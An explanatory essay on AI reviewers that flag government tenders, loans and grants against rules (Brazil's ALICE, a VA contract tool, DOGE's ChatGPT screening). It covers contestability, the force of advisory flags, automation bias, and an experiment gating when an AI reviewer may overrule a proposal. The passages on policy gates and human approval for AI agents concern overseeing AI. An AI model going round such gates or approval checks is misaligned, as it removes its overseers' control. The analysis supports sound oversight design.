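# Overriding an AI governance reviewer: contestability and human authority when automated flags are advisory

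## What an AI governance reviewer does and who decides

An AI governance reviewer is a computer system that checks a proposed decision or action against a set of rules and reports apparent breaches. The proposal may be a contract, grant, loan, product launch or ruling on a benefits claim, and the rules may come from statute, a regulator or the organisation's own policy manual. Auditors, lawyers and compliance officers have long done this work by reading files, but they could often read only a sample. An AI reviewer can check every file, though it will be wrong about many of them.

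One example is ALICE, which Brazil's comptroller general (the CGU, the federal government's internal audit body) created in 2014 to read public tenders. According to *Robot Alice*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of public-sector innovations, ALICE analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023. Erste Bank in Austria has a prototype that checks corporate loan applications against its lending policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that compares confidentiality agreements with a company's written playbook and returns the offending clause, a severity grade and a suggested fix.

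A flag is the reviewer's report that a proposal seems to break a rule. A binding flag stops the proposal. An advisory flag leaves the choice to the decision-maker, the person with formal authority over the proposal, who may override the flag by going ahead anyway. Much of the difficulty is that an official can have the formal power to override but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional backing to use it. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, makes this point about US federal agencies.

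### From proposal to effect

A Brazilian government tender starts when a purchasing unit publishes what it wants to buy and what bidders must prove. ALICE, an automated tool, collects the documents from the government's purchasing portals and compares them with the rules. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022), in *Alice*, describe 40 tests, some on the wording of the documents and some that cross-check them against government databases.

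ALICE emails CGU and the buying body a daily list of the purchases it has analysed, with any alerts attached. It also automatically opens an audit of the purchases that rank highest on value and risk. Auditors then have eight calendar days from publication to confirm or discard the alert, which leaves time to correct the tender before the bidding session. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* also records ALICE's integration into the federal purchasing system, which should show officials alerts while they are still drafting.

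According to Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026), an internal control office at Brazil's Ministry of Defence examines each alert and passes the justified ones, as advice, to the unit running the purchase. That unit remains responsible for approving the tender and decides whether to amend it, cancel it or take some other measure. In 2025 the control office received 127 ALICE reports, 29 of them with an alert, and judged 28 alerts unfounded and one justified. Those 28 never reached the purchasing units as advice, so strictly speaking no decision-maker overrode them. Anyone counting overrides therefore needs to know which office dismissed the flags.

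Finally, an affected person bears the result of the decision without making it. This could be a supplier shut out of a tender by an unlawful condition, or a museum that loses its grant. A missing flag also has effects, because a tender that raises no alert may get no further review.

The people who write the reviewer's rules shape the outcome before the decision-maker sees anything. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes a commission of procurement specialists at CGU that validates the risk analyses and proposes new ones. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, a software engineer with no health-care or government experience built the tool that picked out contracts to cancel, ProPublica reported.

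### Three kinds of reviewer, and how each goes wrong

A reviewer can err by flagging a sound proposal or by missing a breach. The cause of either error depends on how the reviewer compares the proposal with a rule.

The simplest method is a fixed rule that a programmer writes in advance. Some of ALICE's tests search tender documents for set patterns of words; others look up suppliers in registers of barred companies. Such tests are predictable, and anyone who has the rule can repeat them, but they don't account for context. *Matriz de Evidências*, the annex in which the Ministry of Defence gives its reasons for rejecting the alerts, records the same error repeatedly. ALICE has a test for tenders that improperly demand a medicine-manufacturing certificate as a condition of bidding. One hospital's tenders mentioned the certificate but required it only from the winning firm, after the award.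 ALICE raised the alert more than a dozen times in the year because the wording matched, even though the certificate was not a condition of bidding. Another alert concerned an approval that the unit had obtained. Two more referred to requirements that, according to the control office, the tenders did not contain.

Fixed rules also produce false alerts when they encode the wrong law. Dantas and Martins (2022), in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, reviewed 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecoms companies and classed 13 as false. They call for tests that fit state companies, which buy under a different statute from ministries. Their convenience sample was small, and one of the four alerts they counted as justified was still under examination. The other three led to corrections worth about R$18 million by CGU's accounting, so a reviewer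 can be worth using even when most of its alerts are false.

Neither of these Brazilian counts includes the breaches that ALICE missed. A fixed rule misses whatever its programmer did not anticipate. *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation by Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) about a system it developed from ALICE, lists among the first version's faults that every new pattern required a change to the code.

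A statistical reviewer scores each proposal by how far it departs from past cases and flags it when the score crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen. *ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes how the audit court's system checks prices this way. The software finds similar items among past purchases, a language model confirms that they are comparable, and a statistical test sets the range of normal prices. A price outside that range is unusual but not necessarily a breach. An urgent order may cost more for good reason, while an overcharge that every agency has paid for years will look normal. The system returns "inconclusive" when it has fewer than three comparable items, and it needs further tuning for mixed categories of goods. Mendonça and colleagues report 94.1% precision on a limited pilot sample, but the pilot teams were checking whether the system had retrieved truly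 similar items, not whether the prices it flagged were excessive.

The newest kind of reviewer uses a language model to read proposals and rules written in ordinary prose. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes the Erste Bank prototype. The model first extracted 36 rules for loan files from 90 paragraphs of lending policy, and experts can inspect and correct these rules before use. It then checked each application against each rule and returned a justification and one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception (a permitted departure that the file must declare), missing information, or manual review.

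The prototype flagged 11 of the 13 known exceptions in 11 real applications. It missed one because it could not tell whether some conditions at the end of the file belonged to the new loan or an old one. It identified the other but returned "compliant" because the file already declared the exception, so this hardly counts as a miss. The prototype also found problems that manual review had overlooked. But it tended to over-flag, and most of its "missing information" verdicts arose because the rule referred to documents the model could not access. An expert examined only selected findings, so the rate of false flags is unknown.

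Language models also make errors that the other kinds rarely make. They misread plain facts. The Veterans Affairs tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. They also apply vague instructions too broadly. The engineer had told that tool to cancel anything not "directly supporting patient care", and ProPublica found that it flagged a contract for the department's internet service.

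Something similar happened in 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT to sort humanities grants. They asked it whether each grant did "relate at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). In one answer that Fortune (2026) published, ChatGPT flagged a museum's new heating and cooling equipment on the grounds that better preservation helps give diverse audiences access to the collection. Such an error is harder to notice than a wrong keyword match, which is obvious once someone opens the document, because a hurried reader could mistake the fluent explanation for a finding.

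Adding rules produces more false flags, whichever method a reviewer uses. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that check each action of an AI programming agent against 23 rules. The models were inconsistent about what broke the broad rules, and a few false alarms per rule added up to many interruptions. If each of 23 rules wrongly flagged 1% of sound proposals, independently of the others, about 21% of sound proposals (1 − 0.99²³) would receive at least one false flag.

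### Override from inside, challenge from outside

People can dispute a flag in two ways. The decision-maker can override it from inside the organisation, normally before the decision takes effect and with the file at hand. An override is corrective if the flag was wrong and mistaken if the flag was right. An affected person can bring a challenge from outside, which is a formal request to reconsider the flag, a decision based on it, or a decision made despite it. Contestability has several competing definitions, but a check is roughly contestable if people can dispute its output and the dispute can change the result.

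People who challenge a decision are at a disadvantage because they usually arrive after it has been made and may not know whether a reviewer took part. *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes a suit by TRAX International, which lost a $450 million US Army contract. TRAX alleges that an AI tool invented a weakness in its bid and that nobody on the evaluation board checked. Before the suit, the Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests, accepted that the weakness was an error but found it harmless. The Army says the official who made the award did not use AI to evaluate proposals, but according to TRAX, it refused to say whether the board had. US procurement rules establish who has the authority to decide, but no specific acquisition rule governs how far an agency may rely on AI in reaching a decision.

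The challenge to the humanities grant terminations succeeded partly because of who had made the decisions. *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, blocked roughly $100 million of terminations on 7 May 2026. According to the legal site SDNY Blog, McMahon found that DOGE officials had departed from the National Endowment for the Humanities' established grant review process and had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, though no statute authorized them to do so. The order required the government to rescind its termination letters, but not to pay out the money immediately.

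### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Even a decision-maker with clear authority may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can be active, as when an official accepts a bad flag without opening the contract, or passive, as when the official treats a contract as sound because no flag appeared. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. After many alerts, most of them false, people give each new one less attention and dismiss correct alerts along with false ones. The same official can have both problems, skimming the flagged contracts and never opening the rest.

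The number of alerts is partly a design choice. The audit court's pilot lets each participating body set the purchase value above which the system analyses an item, and TCU notes that a lower threshold finds more potential irregularities but gives the team more alerts to investigate. Staff time does not increase to match. In 2021 ALICE raised 4,528 alerts on purchases within CGU's remit, but CGU's audit system held recorded analyses of only 646. This gap does not prove that reviewers were fatigued, because CGU sends only the most critical alerts to mandatory audit and, as Rocha and colleagues point out, officials may have settled others informally. CGU has since switched off its worst-performing tests, and Borges and colleagues report that users trust the system more now that it produces fewer false alerts.

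### A procurement office with 280 flags a month

Published cases rarely record all four outcomes of a check: breaches flagged, breaches missed, sound proposals flagged and sound proposals passed. The following figures are therefore hypothetical. A procurement office puts 2,000 proposed contracts a month through a reviewer, and 100 of them break a rule. The reviewer flags 90 of those 100, but also wrongly flags 190 of the 1,900 sound contracts.

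| Contracts per month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 280 | 1,720 | 2,000 |

All 280 flags are advisory. The official who opens one of them does not know which row it belongs to.

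## What makes an automated check contestable

In the hypothetical procurement office, 190 of the month's 280 flags are wrong. Suppose one of them is for a laptop contract, which the reviewer reported as overpriced after comparing it with past purchases. The supplier believes the reviewer compared its laptops with a cheaper model. The official running the purchase knows the order was urgent, which the office's rules accept as a reason to pay more. Other buyers have complained for months that the price limit is out of date. Published definitions of contestability differ on which of these objections should be able to change the result.

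### Competing definitions

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest definition, under which a contestable system is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, from the first design choices to daily operation. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and identified five features: built-in safeguards, such as a second system that checks the first; controls for correcting outputs; explanations; a way to request human review; and documents that let outsiders scrutinise the system as a whole. Six practices accompany these features, including debate with affected people over data and modelling choices, monitoring after launch and third-party oversight. Under this definition, every objection to the laptop flag counts, so the office would have to correct the comparison, hear the official's argument about urgency, and also give buyers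 and suppliers a way to get the price limit changed.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, had already argued for "contestability by design", which requires developers to treat the ability to dispute a decision as a requirement at every stage. Almada was responding to weaknesses in the right to human intervention under data-protection law. It is unclear whether that right covers decisions that a person makes under the influence of an automated output, as is usual with an advisory flag. People may also lack the information to use the right, and whoever intervenes may have their own biases. In a passage that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes, Almada wants users and third parties at least to be able to seek human intervention effectively. The procurement office might consult suppliers about the price test before launch and state on each flag where to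 dispute it.

*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) restates contestability by design in a form that is easier to check. Under this definition, people can easily ask counter-questions and offer another reading of the same data, and the record gives explicit conditions for revisiting the decision. For example, the laptop flag could carry a note that the office will withdraw it if the comparison machines had half the memory.

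*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017), which concerns a tool to assess and train psychotherapists, defines contestability more narrowly as "humans challenging machine predictions", ideally before a prediction takes effect. The therapist was both the tool's expert user and the person it assessed. In a procurement office these are different people. The official can open the file and correct the flag, while the supplier, who knows most about the laptops, may not know that the flag exists. An office could therefore meet this definition in full without giving the supplier any way to challenge the flag. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) also discusses experts who use decision-support systems, and argues that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability. With an explanation alone, an official can read why the reviewer flagged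 a contract but can't correct the flag.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the newest and narrowest definition. It defines contestability as the provision of information that an affected person can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke a decision. "Revoke" is shorthand for remedies that include review, correction and a rerun. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not meet the higher standard for overturning the result.

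Under this definition, the office would owe the supplier something like the list of comparison purchases, but not a hearing on the price limit in general. Huang and Grote treat the fitness of a whole model as a separate matter, called justification. They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time. Telling the supplier to bid 8% lower would be recourse, while telling it that the office compared its laptops with a specific older model would give it grounds to contest the flag.

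Huang and Grote's definition doesn't cover advisory flags, because it assumes a fully automated decision and sets aside cases in which a person decides with the model's output as advice. In those cases, the affected person would also need to know how the human used the output, since an official can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. The supplier would therefore need to know both what the reviewer reported and how the official used that report.

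### How much information is enough

One easy way to inform an affected person is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would have changed if some input had been different. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Software can produce these explanations without revealing how the model works. Huang and Grote examined whether they give people enough to contest a decision and were mostly pessimistic.

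The main problem is that many counterfactuals are true at once. The reviewer might have passed the laptop contract at a lower price, with a different product code, or with another set of past purchases for comparison. Only some of these reveal the error, and an organisation that wants to avoid a dispute can disclose one that doesn't. Checking for discrimination requires testing even more counterfactuals, because a decision may depend on a combination of features. A hiring model might reject a candidate it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing race alone or sex alone would have made no difference. With *k* suspect features, each with one alternative value, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations of changes to test, or 1,023 for ten features.

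Plain errors of fact can be checked more simply. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant whose bank holds the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might reveal the mistake by luck, but the bank could just show the applicant the record and ask whether it is right. The procurement office could do the same with the price, the product code and the comparison items. For harder cases, Huang and Grote propose that affected people put a limited number of their own queries to the model, with a case worker's help. They limit the number because enough queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. They argue from examples and did not try the scheme on real applicants.

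### The appeal after the event

Outside the research literature, most people who write about contestability seem to picture an appeal. In 2019 an Australian government discussion paper proposed an AI ethics framework that made contestability a principle in its own right. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 of 116 published responses that used words such as contest, appeal, redress or compensation. Most of these 65 described contestability as something that happens after the decision, through the channels that already exist for human decisions: internal review, then an ombudsman, regulator or court. But the AI Now Institute, a research group, suggested designing due process into the systems themselves, and some health bodies considered how clinicians could dispute an output from within the system, which is closer to an override than to an appeal.

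The responses came mainly from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what welfare claimants or small suppliers would want. Lyons and colleagues also suspect that respondents may have defaulted to procedures they knew. The study does show that organisations asked to provide contestability will probably set up a complaints process, unless someone specifies more. There was also disagreement about what an appeal should cover. The discussion paper referred to challenging the "use or output" of an algorithm, and many respondents wanted to add its training data, its decision rules and the part played by any human decision-maker.

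### For and against the broad reading

Australia's "robo-debt" scheme is a strong argument for going beyond individual appeals. Over four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts, leaving recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. ALICE's false alerts about medicine-manufacturing certificates show the same problem in a much milder form, since an office can reject the same misreading repeatedly without anyone changing the test.

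The broad reading also covers missed breaches. In the hypothetical month, the reviewer fails to flag ten contracts that break a rule. A rival bidder harmed by one of them has no flag to dispute, but might still have grounds to question how the reviewer works.

The objection to the broad reading is that too much can count as contestability. An office could hold a workshop with suppliers and publish a description of its system, yet still give the laptop supplier no way to raise a dispute. Alfrink and colleagues warn of "participation theater" and acknowledge that designers could use dispute procedures to cover for negligence. The framework has also had little testing. Many of the papers it draws on were not based on interventions that had been tried, and Alfrink and colleagues left validation to later work. Yurrita and colleagues, writing about public-sector AI, likewise describe most earlier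 research on contestability as theoretical.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, tried out the framework in a design exercise on parking enforcement in Amsterdam. The city uses camera cars that read number plates and check them against a national register. A human inspector looks at four photographs before a fine goes out, and the owner can see photographs online and appeal within six weeks. The team made a concept video of a more contestable version and interviewed 17 civil servants about it. The interviews revealed obstacles over who would represent the public, how the scheme would fit with existing democratic procedures, and whether the city had the capacity to run it. These are useful warnings, but nobody in the study contested a real decision.

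The narrow reading is much easier to audit. An auditor can check whether a particular supplier received enough information to trigger a review. Huang and Grote also reasonably argue that the information needed to judge a model for a whole population may differ from what one person needs to dispute one decision. But giving someone information doesn't oblige anyone to answer their objections. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or general opposition to the result. As Alfrink and colleagues summarise Sarra's account, the affected person and the person in control must exchange arguments about the particular case, including why the decision is justified. An office that sent the supplier the whole file but ignored the reply would not meet this requirement.

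It seems sensible to give each affected person at least what the narrow definition requires, to extend that definition to cover what the human decision-maker did, and to add a duty to respond. The office also needs a separate route for disputes about the rules, because individual suppliers have little reason to pursue them once their own contracts have gone through.

### Checking a decision against a specification

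Even a good explanation of the laptop flag doesn't show whether the reviewer followed its rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the organisation write a formal specification of the constraints its system must meet, called a compliance contract. Lawyers and developers list the applicable laws and standards, turn each into a concrete condition, and encode the conditions in a language that a computer can check. They discuss the result with staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. When somebody disputes a decision, the organisation checks whether the system kept to the contract in that case.

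Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline but said that the use of an algorithm had no bearing on the outcome. Lufthansa had argued, in part, that its prices were comparable to those of earlier years. The researchers turn that argument into a condition that the price range of a booking tier may not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same tier, route and day over the previous five years. Another condition is that cheaper tiers must be full before more expensive ones go on sale. Checking a disputed fare requires a record of the inputs, when each tier sold out, and which version of the algorithm was in use that day.

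For a governance reviewer, the specification would constrain the reviewer's own conduct. It might allow a price flag only where the comparison items have the same product code and similar memory, or a certificate alert only where the tender demands the certificate before the award. The false alerts about hospital tenders would fail the certificate condition. However, a specification can be wrong in the same way as the reviewer. If it applies the purchasing law for ministries to a state-owned company, the check will confirm the false alert. The 30% limit in the Lufthansa example is also an interpretation of "comparable", and an affected person might reasonably dispute it.

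Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world. Deciding whether an order was urgent enough to justify a higher price requires interpreting an unclear standard and knowing the outside circumstances. The researchers did not build the system, and the Lufthansa contract exists only as an example on paper.

### Recording the dispute so that others can recompute it

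*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a newer design that keeps a record of the argument. AI agents propose labels for sensor readings and service records from industrial equipment, and a data steward, an employee who knows the equipment, has to approve them. Akhtar and Freeman object that in ordinary approval, a click shows who approved a label but not what that person checked.

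In one design, several agents submit arguments for or against each candidate label. Every argument cites a source and carries a base score between 0 and 1. The steward can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the software recalculates after each change. Nothing enters the catalogue until the steward has finished. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the model this design follows, in which a contestable system includes methods of both explanation and redress. When a decision is laid out as claims that support or attack one another, a person can dispute one claim without refuting the whole decision.

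The scoring rule updates the strength of every argument repeatedly, ten times in the worked example:

new strength = σ(base score + 0.3 × sum of supporters' strengths − 0.3 × sum of attackers' strengths)

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A candidate's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it, and the candidate with the highest margin wins.

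Akhtar and Freeman work through a fictional warranty claim in which an air handler has either a faulty sensor or a loose damper linkage. One argument that the sensor is faulty, drawn from a fault code, has a base score of 0.70. Two supporting arguments start at 0.65 and 0.80, and two attacking arguments start at 0.75 each, so the first update gives σ(0.70 + 0.3 × 1.45 − 0.3 × 1.50) = σ(0.685), or about 0.665. After ten updates, the sensor explanation scores 0.907 and the linkage explanation 0.839. The steward then notices that one supporting argument relies on a service bulletin for serial numbers 1000 to 1999, while this unit is number 2407. The steward rejects that argument and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor had not cleared the fault. The sensor's margin drops to −1.016, and the linkage becomes the favored explanation. An auditor can repeat the calculation from the stored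 arguments without rerunning a language model.

This proves only that the arithmetic follows from the arguments. Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores in the warranty example, and in their working software the agent that writes an argument also scores it. The same claim form can count twice if two arguments draw on it. Any argument the steward adds enters at 0.85, equal to the highest-scored argument in the example, so a steward can tip a close case fairly easily. That may be right where a human is supposed to have the last word, but the final margin then doesn't independently confirm the human's view.

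The software has run the full process on one synthetic sensor reading, out of 247 at an imaginary site. It overwrites an argument if the steward edits it a second time, so it doesn't yet keep the complete history the design requires. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured the effect on workload or decision quality. Their design also lets only the steward contest a check. A procurement office that copied it would have a good record of overrides but would still need a way for the supplier to submit an argument.

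### A test for a particular check

Lyons and colleagues found respondents asking what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. With a deadline and a remedy added, those questions make a workable test. It helps to ask them separately for the facts, the application of the rule and the rule itself, because a process that handles one may be useless for the others. For the laptop contract, adequate answers might look like this:

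| What is in dispute | Who may dispute it | Before whom | By when | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts: the reviewer used a cheaper model for comparison | The official or the supplier | Someone who can correct the record | Before the office signs or refuses the contract | Correct the record and run the check again |
| The rule's application: the order was urgent, and the rule allows for urgency | The official or the supplier | Someone with authority to set the flag aside | Before the office signs or refuses the contract | Withdraw the flag or confirm it, with reasons |
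| The rule itself: the price limit is out of date | Buyers, suppliers and their associations | The body that sets the rule | At any time, with a fixed period for the reply | Change the limit and recheck the flags that relied on it |

The first two rows list the supplier because it may have facts that the official lacks, but it can use them only if the office tells it about the flag in time. Challenges to the rule itself have to go elsewhere, because an official who sets aside the laptop flag has no power to change the price limit. If nobody in the office knows who does, the reviewer will raise the same wrong flag on the next order.

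## Deciding what force a flag has

While the supplier and the office argue about the laptop flag, the office needs to know whether it may sign the contract. That depends on the flag's force, which is its effect on a proposal before anyone has settled whether the flag is right. An organisation sets the force when it configures the reviewer, and can vary it by rule.

### Five levels of force

| Level | What the flag does | If nobody responds |
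|---|---|---|
| Note | Appears on the file or in an email | The proposal goes ahead |
| Required answer | Prompts the decision-maker for a written reason | The proposal goes ahead, and the record shows that nobody gave a reason |
| Hold | Stops the proposal until someone accepts or overrides the flag | The proposal waits |
| Second signature | Stops the proposal until another person also agrees to the override | The proposal waits, even if the decision-maker has acted |
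| Block | Stops the proposal, with no override available | The proposal fails unless someone amends it or changes the rule |

A block is binding. The other four levels are advisory, but they differ a great deal in practice. An unattended hold has the same effect as a block, while an unread note has no effect.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns clinicians about orders that seem unsafe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which they consider irrelevant. Alerts that interrupt the clinician probably work better than passive ones, which require no response. Every study of passive alerts in the review reported a benefit, but none was a randomised trial.

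Better evidence supports requiring an answer. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of ways to discourage needless antibiotics. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes one of them. Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines had to type a reason, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, they could still prescribe, but the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

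According to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in that group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the prompt accounts for only about seven percentage points of the drop. In a related pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the software suppressed the alert for patients whose chronic conditions exempted them from the guidelines, so clinicians didn't have to explain obvious exceptions. A procurement office could copy this design almost unchanged. The official could sign the laptop contract without explaining the price, but any auditor who opened the file would see that the explanation was missing.

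Needing another person's agreement is a bigger obstacle, and it discourages overrides of correct and incorrect flags alike. In a trial at two Philadelphia medical centres, software objected when clinicians ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. One group could usually get past the alert only by calling the pharmacy. Penn Medicine reported that clinicians in that group held off on the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial early after four patients did not get a drug when they needed it, although none of them came to harm.

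Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a supervisor's sign-off similarly in child-welfare screening. Any office that requires a second signature needs to name the signatory and a deputy and set a deadline for their response. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making language-model applications accountable, describes escalation in terms of triggers, named parties and response times. A second signature adds only delay if both people approve without reading, and *LAAF* warns that sign-off becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded.

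Anyone buying a reviewer should ask what happens at each level, because the usual labels are used inconsistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for an alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that block the action or require a third party to override them. The North Carolina study also describes pre-filled defaults, where the software enters a compliant amount, such as a three-day supply of opioids. If a reviewer edits draft contracts this way, its corrections stand unless someone changes them, even when they are wrong.

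### When nobody responds

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, that compared claimants' answers with their employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they differed. If the system registered no reply within ten days, it automatically found fraud, according to an interview on Michigan Public (2015). The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% wrong. That figure probably doesn't hold for the whole system, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of about 47.5% for the cases reviewed that year. Even the lower rate is very high for a finding of fraud that a person could incur by missing a questionnaire.

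In the UK, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments before claimants could reply. It matched benefit records against airline data to find people who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. In the first rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

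HMRC had also removed a safeguard from its 2024 pilot, in which staff first checked payroll records to see whether the parent was still earning wages in the UK. Dunton (2026) explains in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and judged the check too complicated for temporary workers. It moved the check to the end of the process but still suspended payments at the start. The share of investigated matches that proved ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). If the staff meant to check a flag are unavailable, the organisation should lower the flag's force or delay the launch.

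In Michigan, the people who did not reply were those affected, who may have moved house or not understood the letter. A safer default is to have an official look at the case when no reply arrives. When it is the official who does not reply, the office may want a timer so that held proposals do not wait forever. If the proposal is released when the timer runs out, the hold becomes a delayed note, and anyone who wants the contract signed only has to wait. Cancelling the proposal instead turns the hold into a delayed block. Passing the case to a named deputy avoids both problems, provided the deputy has time to read it.

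### Choosing a level

One way to choose is to suppose that nobody will look at a flagged contract before its deadline, so the office must decide in advance whether such contracts go ahead or stop. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *B* the cost of letting a breach through, and *D* the cost of stopping a sound contract. Stopping is the better default when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as

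*B* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

In the hypothetical procurement office, 90 of 280 flags are right, so stopping on a flag makes sense if a breach does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless stop (190/90). At Brazil's Ministry of Defence, where the control office judged 28 of 29 ALICE alerts unfounded, a breach would have to do more than 28 times as much harm for stopping to make sense. Doing this calculation separately for each rule is worthwhile because a lookup in a register of barred suppliers may be right nearly every time, while a price test in the same reviewer is mostly wrong.

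Both kinds of harm depend on what the organisation can undo. If the office can correct a contract after signature, a note may be enough. If the money can't be recovered once it is paid, a hold is easier to justify. But stopping a proposal can also do lasting harm, as when a patient goes without a needed drug or a small supplier runs out of cash.

A strong flag should also rest on something people can check from a record. An official can confirm in a minute that a supplier is on the barred list or that an approval is missing from the file, but can't determine from a record whether a contract "directly supports patient care", the phrase that led to errors by the Veterans Affairs tool.

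Finally, a rule that leaves room for judgement should not produce a block. A block on high prices, for instance, would stop the official from making the exception for urgent orders.

On these criteria, the procurement office might block contracts with barred suppliers, as long as someone can quickly correct the error when a supplier is misidentified. It might hold contracts that lack a mandatory approval, require a written reason for a high price, and merely note unusual wording. A second signature suits serious breaches that are hard to undo but for which the rules allow exceptions, such as a large contract awarded without competition.

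The level can also vary from case to case. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a language-model system that handles appeals when health insurers refuse to approve treatment. The system sent five of 11 test cases, whose answers seemed clear, to a queue where people review a 10% sample. The other six needed human review before the decision took effect. Mandatory review of everything would have saved no staff time. However, 11 cases are too few to show that the system can tell clear cases from difficult ones, and a mistake in the sampled queue has about a 90% chance of going unseen.

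Too many holds also cause problems. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They warn that frequent demands for supervision interrupt work, and that a person supervising an agent may not be paying attention. Some of these agents let users set the conditions for requesting approval. The people whose proposals a governance reviewer checks should not control that setting, because the buyer under most pressure could downgrade every hold to a note.

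### Making the reviewer prove the breach

An evidence gate is a rule that lets a reviewer's finding bind only if it comes with a record of the breach that a person or program can check. Ali (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a gate in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*

In the experiment, a language model reviews a proposed choice among seven options. The choice must give the best overall result among the options that satisfy a protected constraint. Ali used two sets of 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, the options are policies at various distances from the preferences of seven imaginary constituents. A policy must not be too far from the preferences of one protected constituent, and the best permitted policy has the smallest total weighted distance from all seven. In the portfolio tasks, the options are bundles of public projects. A bundle must stay within a budget and reach enough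 of a protected group, and the best permitted bundle has the greatest total benefit.

The reviewer fills in a form with the proposal's figures, a judgement on whether the proposal breaks the constraint, a recommended option and that option's figures. Ali applied two rules to the same completed form, so any difference in outcome came only from the reviewer's authority. Under broad authority, the recommendation replaces the proposal whenever software can read the form. Under the evidence gate, it replaces the proposal only if the form correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. A program checks the figures against the task data.

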